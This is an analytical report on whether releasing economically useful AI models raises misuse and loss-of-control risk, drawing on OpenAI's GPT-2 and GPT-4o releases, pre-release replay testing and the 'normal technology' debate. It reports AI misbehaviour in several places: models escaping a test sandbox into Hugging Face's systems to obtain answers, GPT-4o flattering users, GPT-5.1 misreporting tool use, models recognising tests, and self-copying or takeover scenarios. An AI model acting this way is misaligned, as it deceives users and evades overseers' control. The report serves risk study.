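# Whether deploying economically useful AI models raises or lowers misuse and loss-of-control risk

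## Useful models, release and the two risks

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to recover the cost. Before releasing a new model, its developer has to decide who may use it, how soon and under what limits. This decision depends partly on two risks, that people will use the model to do serious harm (misuse) and that the model itself will act against the wishes of the people running it (loss of control). Some people think wide commercial use reduces both risks, because developers learn from it and defenders get the same tools as attackers. Others think the capabilities that make a model worth paying for also make it more dangerous, and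 that selling it spreads the danger and funds the next model.

The dispute is harder to settle because useful and dangerous abilities are mostly the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the clearest examples: a system that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Such abilities are usually called dual-use. The ability to work alone for hours, which customers pay for, is also dual-use. An attacker would want it too, and it gives the model more room to go wrong before anyone checks.

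A model can gain a dangerous skill without its developer aiming for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, yet *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had not trained it on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, or suppress a skill through later training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that suppressing a skill also removes some of its good uses. A developer might leave out much of virology, but every part of bug-finding that criminals use also has legitimate uses.

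### The two risks and the forms of release

Misuse means people deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, such as a criminal group using one to write ransomware. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot reliably stop or reverse. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for more extreme cases, in which nobody has control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. This report uses the wider definition, which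 includes bounded as well as strict loss of control.

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person wants the harm. A model that helps a thief as instructed is under control but still dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this distinction and describes a case that involved both risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the test's answers.

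The evidence for misuse is stronger than the evidence for loss of control, because misuse leaves victims and logs. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-replication and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it cannot settle much about the models of late 2026.

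Release comes in several forms. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model for research, coding or testing, before or without public release. Public release makes a model available to anyone who pays or signs up. Staged release widens access in steps with checks between them. For example, a developer might admit a hundred testers, study what went wrong, and then admit ten thousand. Trusted access, a related approach, gives a model or its riskier functions only to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview, giving it only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies.

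An open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Unlike the other forms of release, this one is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once they are out, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. "Safeguards" here means all the measures that limit harm from a model, including refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks and the security of the weights.

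A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A company might promise, for example, to tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. Such rules have already shaped the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the practice of older industries. American aviation rules state a tolerable risk directly: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI capability threshold uses ability as a proxy for risk, which leaves out who is trying to do harm and what obstacles they face.

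### Where the harm could start

Every copy of a model runs somewhere, and it helps to sort possible harms by where that is. Over any period,

total risk = risk inside the developer + risk from customers' use + risk from copies and rival models elsewhere

Risk here means expected harm, which is the likelihood of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over the period. The first term covers everything a model might do during internal use. The second covers customers on the developer's own service, including criminals with accounts. The third covers stolen and downloaded copies, as well as other companies' comparable models.

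Suppose a developer has a new model ready and must choose whether to use it only internally for a year or release it to the public immediately. The figures below are invented and give the expected harm over that year in arbitrary units.

| Source of risk | Model withheld | Model released, defenders act fast | Model released, defenders act slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | 4 | 3 | 3 |
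| Customers' use of the new model | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Copies and rival models elsewhere | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 12 |

Release lowers the first row from 4 to 3 because customers report a fault that the developer's staff had missed. It raises the second from 0 to 3 because some customers will be criminals and some will give the model work it handles badly. Whether release lowers the total depends on the third row. If hospitals and banks use the new model to repair their software before a rival's model reaches attackers, the rival's model can do less damage and the total falls to 9. If they are slow, the year's total is higher than it would have been without release.

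Small changes could reverse the result again. Revenue might bring forward a stronger model and raise the first row the following year. Releasing the weights would move copies from the second row to the third, where the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them. The first row also changes if the developer withholds the model, because staff keep using and improving it while the gap widens between what the developer has and what the public can use.

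Releasing a model will nearly always raise the risk from customers' use, except where it replaces an older model that behaves worse. Anyone who argues that release lowers total risk must therefore show that it lowers one of the other two terms by more. Those terms are harder to observe, since one is inside a company, out of public view, and the other is spread across the world.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

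Much of the argument over the third term is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk, since instructional videos already explain it.

One way to measure a model's contribution to misuse risk is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the tools they already had. Uplift depends on the task and the person. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage laboratory work. A novice with a protocol still has to carry out that work, but for a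 trained team that already has a laboratory, the same help might supply the one thing missing.

It is harder to decide what to compare a release with. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some sceptics who said Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is a fair point about marginal risk, but it doesn't settle whether releasing either model was wise, and each company could use the other as its excuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had warned that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its top risk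 level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a strict reading of that policy, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that neither model was unique.

Developers also don't agree on a baseline for comparing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline moves, total risk can climb while each step looks acceptable, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. For example, ten releases that each raise risk by 5 percent over the previous level raise it by 63 percent in total.

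The comparison is still useful in practice for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test a release most heavily when it exceeds the best closed models and more lightly when it falls well below them. It adds that a comparison on release day is not conclusive, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections further.

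Marginal risk is hard to apply to loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of a harm without language models and then how much they add, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. The defence that others have released a similar model is also much weaker for loss-of-control risk than for misuse risk. A criminal who already has one capable model gains little from a second of equal strength, whereas a second company running a poorly controlled model adds another chance of an escape.

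### What the model touches and what it may do

The same model can be nearly harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a serious loss of control: the model can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and its deployment environment gives it the opportunity. They use "deployment environment" to mean how the system is used and its technical and institutional setting, and they single out three features of it.

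Criticality is the importance of the systems the model touches, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing platforms. Access is the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as running code, opening accounts or moving money. A model that answers questions in a shop's chat window scores low on all three. With access to cloud infrastructure, the same model might be able to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, which matters a great deal if it is inclined to keep itself running.

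The environment also affects the risk of misuse, because attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. They can then use the model to do anything its owner has allowed it to do. The harm could range from a nuisance, if the model is a shopping assistant, to leaving a company's whole network open, if the model guards that network.

Stix and colleagues argue that because researchers understand so little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, decision-makers should restrict the conditions in which AI systems are deployed and give each system only the permissions its task needs. Unlike capability thresholds, this approach doesn't depend on knowing which abilities are dangerous. But permissions are much of what makes an AI agent worth buying. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* expects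 companies to run powerful models autonomously, at massive scale and with wide scope to act, because doing so will be very productive. If so, as models become more capable, users will be tempted to loosen the restrictions on them.

Withholding a model also doesn't keep it in a safe environment. An unreleased model may be writing the code that trains its successor, and Bengio and colleagues count AI development among the critical sectors, alongside government decision-making and infrastructure. A model could speed up AI research, or even do it without people, before it had any outside customers. Redwood Research's very uncertain guess is that, if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment, AI that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to closer to 5 percent for AI that made research ten times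 faster, and to 25 percent for AI just able to do the research without people.

### How release might lower or raise risk

People who favour release propose four ways in which it lowers risk:

- Developers learn from use, since customers run into faults and abuses that tests miss.
- Defenders get the tools, and can repair software or detect attacks before criminals catch up.
- Power spreads, so that no single company or government alone holds the strongest systems.
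- Customers demand reliability, which gives developers a commercial reason to make models do as their users intend.

Their opponents have four of their own:

- Useful skills are dual use, and every new account is a possible attacker's account.
- Buyers want autonomy, and so hand models more access and more permissions.
- Revenue speeds up development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories, each of which bears only its share of the common danger but keeps the full gain from going faster. Removing the commercial prize for leading closes between 39 and just over 90 percent of the gap between racing and coordination, depending on whether it comes after or before making the laboratories count the whole danger. The settings are illustrative, so the direction deserves more trust than the size.
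- Society comes to depend on the models. People may hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them in practice, a slow form of lost control that needs no rebellious machine.

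## OpenAI's case for releasing in steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI has made the best-known version of the argument that developers learn from use. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model, watch what people do with it, fix what goes wrong, and use the lessons to make the next model safer. The company came to this view over several years, starting with GPT-2, which it at first declined to release in full.

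### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. Instead, OpenAI released a version less than a tenth the size for researchers to download.

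MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers saw this as a sensible precaution and others as a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should withhold the model but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing them up.

In May 2019 OpenAI decided to release the GPT-2 models in stages, from smallest to largest. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

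During those gaps OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research teams. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, showing that extremists could do the same.

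Readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The full model was only slightly more convincing than a version already public, which was another reason OpenAI was more inclined to release it. This is an argument from marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline, so it is open to the "boiling frog" objection.

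By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or documentation for doing so, and no actual cases. This evidence is limited because the public had only the smaller versions until that month. A criminal who found the 774-million-parameter model too incoherent for phishing might have found the full model good enough. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

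Withholding the model gave the field only limited time before others replicated it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI had expected something like this. In February it had argued that its strategy would limit who could publish such a model at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

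Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later joined Anthropic, came to think that well-founded forecasts of AI risk do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

Users downloaded the weights at each stage of the GPT-2 release, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version it had already released, though it could have held back the next one. OpenAI later released GPT-3 and InstructGPT first in private betas to a small group of users. It ran these models on its own service, so it could cut off access.

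### From a precaution to a doctrine

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that releasing models in steps would help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He thought it was very hard to plan for such systems in the abstract because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He favored releasing weaker systems first and learning from them, so that society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". He argued that a gradual transition would also give people and governments time to adapt and make rules while the stakes were fairly low.

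Altman said the balance between the benefits and risks of release might shift, for example if releases helped malicious actors too much or sped up an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans. He did not say how anyone would recognise such a shift.

OpenAI restated the argument in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. In that case, developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It concluded that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

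Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to this account of 2019. He argued that the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He wrote that none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap.

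The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated worries were about ordinary misuse such as spam and fake news, and he helped write the May update that defined staged release. But OpenAI's version has some basis, because in February it had set out no stages and had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

Brundage worried mainly that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless anyone with a concern had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, as far as anyone knows, but nobody could have been sure of that in February 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He also quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's statement, which called the company's caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the apparent power of such systems. OpenAI later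 changed the word to "outsized".

### What the argument assumes

The case for iterative deployment as a safety measure needs four premises:

1. Progress is continuous, so no model is suddenly far more capable than the last.
2. Each model resembles the next closely enough for lessons to carry over.
3. Failures at each step are small and reversible.
4. Developers act on what they learn, even when that means stopping.

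If progress comes in jumps, the first model able to cause a catastrophe could arrive before any weaker model has shown the danger. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks several jumps have already happened, and lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible cases. None of these caused a disaster, but he worries about a future jump at which existing safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He expects the two to coincide because greater capability would cause both.

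Even when progress is steady, lessons from one model may not apply to the next. A model that works alone for a day may arrive only a few months after one that answers questions, but it can fail in ways the earlier model could not. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be so similar. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If so, a good record with one model is only weak evidence about a successor that OpenAI trained differently.

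The severity of failures matters because developers learn from a release by seeing what goes wrong. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, the developer will see it about ten times in a trial of a million. That does little harm if each case is a piece of bad advice, but even one case is too many if it gives a working recipe for a pathogen to someone who means to use it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, similarly objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

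How easily a developer can reverse a release depends on its form. Mowshowitz accepts that developers can release a model much more aggressively when they keep it on their own servers, since they have better options if something goes wrong. But controlling the servers doesn't help if the model has already copied itself elsewhere or a customer has already used it to steal data.

The premise that developers will act on what they learn is the most vulnerable to commercial pressure. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop". He thinks OpenAI follows the policy mainly for business reasons, and that these happen to agree with the safety case at present. If the two conflicted, a company that needed the revenue might keep releasing models and still call it learning. There is some evidence that OpenAI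 will stop. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported one such decision in late September 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

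A release can raise risk even if all four premises hold, because it changes what everyone else does. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of use, interest and spending on AI, and bring OpenAI money and attention. The surge adds to the risk from rival models, however much OpenAI learned about its own. Releases also set a precedent. If every company gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, it becomes harder for any of them to wait.

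### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, under conditions close to ideal for iterative deployment. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It expected this one to be subtle, so it made no special announcement. The model also ran on OpenAI's own service, where the company could restore the previous version.

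The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests.

Training on users' ratings had helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

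OpenAI tested the update before launching it. The results of its automated tests of behaviour were mostly good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI discouraged it in its published rules for its models and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

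The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been in public use for about five days. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

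This supports part of OpenAI's argument, because wide use exposed a fault within days that testing had missed, and the company could withdraw the model. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

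But OpenAI had already released this update in steps. It tried the update on a small number of users before deciding whether to release it more widely, and it made the wrong decision because it was measuring whether people liked the model. Training had gone wrong in much the same way. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident. Staged release protects people when the developer can detect the relevant harm at each stage, and in this case OpenAI was not measuring it. The rollback also had limits, since it would not have restored the job of anyone who had quit with the model's encouragement.

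The episode is also mixed evidence for the claim that customers' demand makes models safer. Users' ratings pushed the model towards flattery, and within a week users' feedback helped to get it withdrawn. Demand is most likely to help when the customer can see a fault and is harmed by it. A company will complain if its coding agent deletes a database, and may switch to a competitor. Flattery is harder for the person receiving it to notice. The incentive is worse for misuse, because a criminal who gets working malware is satisfied and other people bear the harm. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery but does not address harm to others.

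### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A developer can learn some of what a release would teach it before releasing the model. OpenAI described a way to do this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). Its researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, delete the older model's final response and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then count known kinds of bad behaviour in the new responses and search for new kinds. After release, they can compare the forecast with how the model actually behaved.

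OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Its forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common 92 percent of the time.

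The researchers found one new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the step as a web search. OpenAI established only after release that replaying conversations would have revealed this beforehand.

Replay also addresses the problem that a model may recognise a conventional test and behave better than it otherwise would. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests. It identified conventional tests almost every time.

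The method works much worse for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The cases that matter most for catastrophic misuse may well be that rare, and OpenAI still relies on specialists who attack the model to find them.

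Replay also depends on earlier exposure, since the conversations come from people who used the previous model. Like the earlier premise that each model resembles the next, it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But people will ask a stronger model for things they knew the old one couldn't do, and old conversations contain few such requests. An attacker's new uses are especially likely to be missing. Replay also might not have caught the GPT-4o problem. The new responses would have shown the flattery, but someone would still have had to look for it.

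OpenAI has extended the method to agents that write code. It replayed 120,000 of its employees' work sessions, using another language model to imitate the tools so that the agent could not touch live systems. This lets a developer test a model before its own staff use it, which could reduce the risk inside the company as well as from customers. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI also applied the argument for iterative deployment to limited internal use.

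Outsiders have trouble checking such forecasts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually cannot share private conversations. When OpenAI instead used 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent auditor could still use forecasts that accurate, but only the developer has the data to make the better ones.

Altman continues to defend learning from release, in stronger terms. In November 2026 he told the DealBook summit that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report. His claim is no longer quite true of common faults in ordinary conversation, since OpenAI can now estimate many of them before release. It is closer to the truth for rare failures and new uses, where learning through release could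 also do the most harm.

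## Whether wide use makes society more resilient or more dependent

OpenAI's argument for release concerns what the developer learns. A broader argument is that hospitals, employers, courts and regulators decide what they will trust AI to do, and their caution may limit the harm whatever the laboratories build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. Critics reply that AI is spreading much faster than those technologies did. Others worry that even if AI spreads slowly, makes money and works as intended, it could leave people with little say over their own society.

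### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, meaning new methods such as large language models, from diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use across society. In between, companies have to build products and people have to decide to use them, and each step takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks both arise mainly from use, so a sudden jump in what models can do won't necessarily cause a sudden jump in harm.

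Electricity is one precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information works very well for identifying cases in old records, but it can't provide a useful warning because the doctor has already spotted the disease by then.

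Narayanan and Kapoor think problems like this explain why institutions move slowly. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Developers of self-driving cars have also been cautious. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to come into regular use on public roads, because nobody could safely let an unproven car learn from its crashes. The sepsis tool is a poor example of caution, though, because hospitals were already using it when its failure showed up.

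The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in 2025 expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a question into ChatGPT without asking the hospital. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which once spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

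Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion." They argue that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 percent shows how much the results depend on what a survey counts as use.

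They also report that, almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the kind of model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are evidently just awkward menus, which a developer can fix in one update, whereas retraining a profession or rewriting a law takes much longer.

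AI was clearly in wide use by 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard writing in a personal capacity, put the number of ChatGPT users at nearly a billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products in September.

The effect on the economy was much harder to see. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. So the 2026 figures favour the AI Futures Project's view of how widely AI is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of its economic effect. These figures don't show how many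 important decisions now rest on a model's answer, which matters more for risk. The AI Futures Project points out that an official could set a country's tariff rates from a single chatbot session, which would add almost nothing to the hours of use.

### Adopters with few brakes

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they can use a new model for AI research as soon as it exists. If that research speeds up enough, a company could have models with very dangerous abilities before hospitals have adopted even the previous year's models.

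The brakes on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work poorly for militaries and AI laboratories. Their original essay explicitly excludes military AI. As for laboratories, they argue that a model cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. For example, a better model still has to wait for patients to go through a drug trial. They concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. The concession matters more now because by late 2026 models were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

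Outside obstacles such as slow adoption also limit useful work more than they limit harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A thief can start using a model the day it comes out, while a bank may spend two years approving it. Customers' caution also cannot stop a model from escaping during internal testing, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will cause sudden mass unemployment, but it gives little reason to worry less about crime or escape.

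### Commercial reasons to keep AI under control

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to favour AI that people can control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They imagine someone sending a robot to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and the maker would have to redesign it. An organisation would want to see a system succeed at many small jobs before trusting it with a large one, and systems that take orders too literally would fail early.

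Narayanan and Kapoor's real-world example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, which helped Waymo pull ahead. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety accounted for much of the difference in the companies' success.

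Regulators played a large part in that result by taking away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that markets often fail to produce safety without government action. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers all competed by neglecting safety until governments made them bear the cost. Their more recent example is social media, where harm is harder to trace. It is clear whose car hit someone, but researchers still argue about whether a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media. GPT-4o's flattery is an example of the second kind.

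A model that behaves well only while people are watching would be even harder for the market to catch, because it would do well at all the small jobs and so be given the large one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other models to look for signs of deception. They would also put ordinary controls on each system, such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and access limited to what its task requires.

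The AI Futures Project accepts these controls for AI of roughly human ability and thinks they would buy valuable time, but its members doubt that they would hold against something far more capable. Good passwords, they argue, stop most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, and the CIA, however good its computer security, still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. Developers of very capable AI will likewise need to know that it isn't working against them. Both sides want the controls but disagree about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can far outdo people using AI, except in a few areas such as chess. Mathematics is probably another exception, since by mid-2026 an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. But Narayanan and Kapoor's firmest predictions are about forecasting world events and persuading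 people to act against their own interests, where better reasoning may help less.

### Preparing society for misuse and accidents

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, society can prepare for them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and prefer it to "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email to a company's employee might be marketing or phishing, and only the sender knows which. They would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the email. They would guard against biological weapons at the points where people buy materials or order synthetic DNA.

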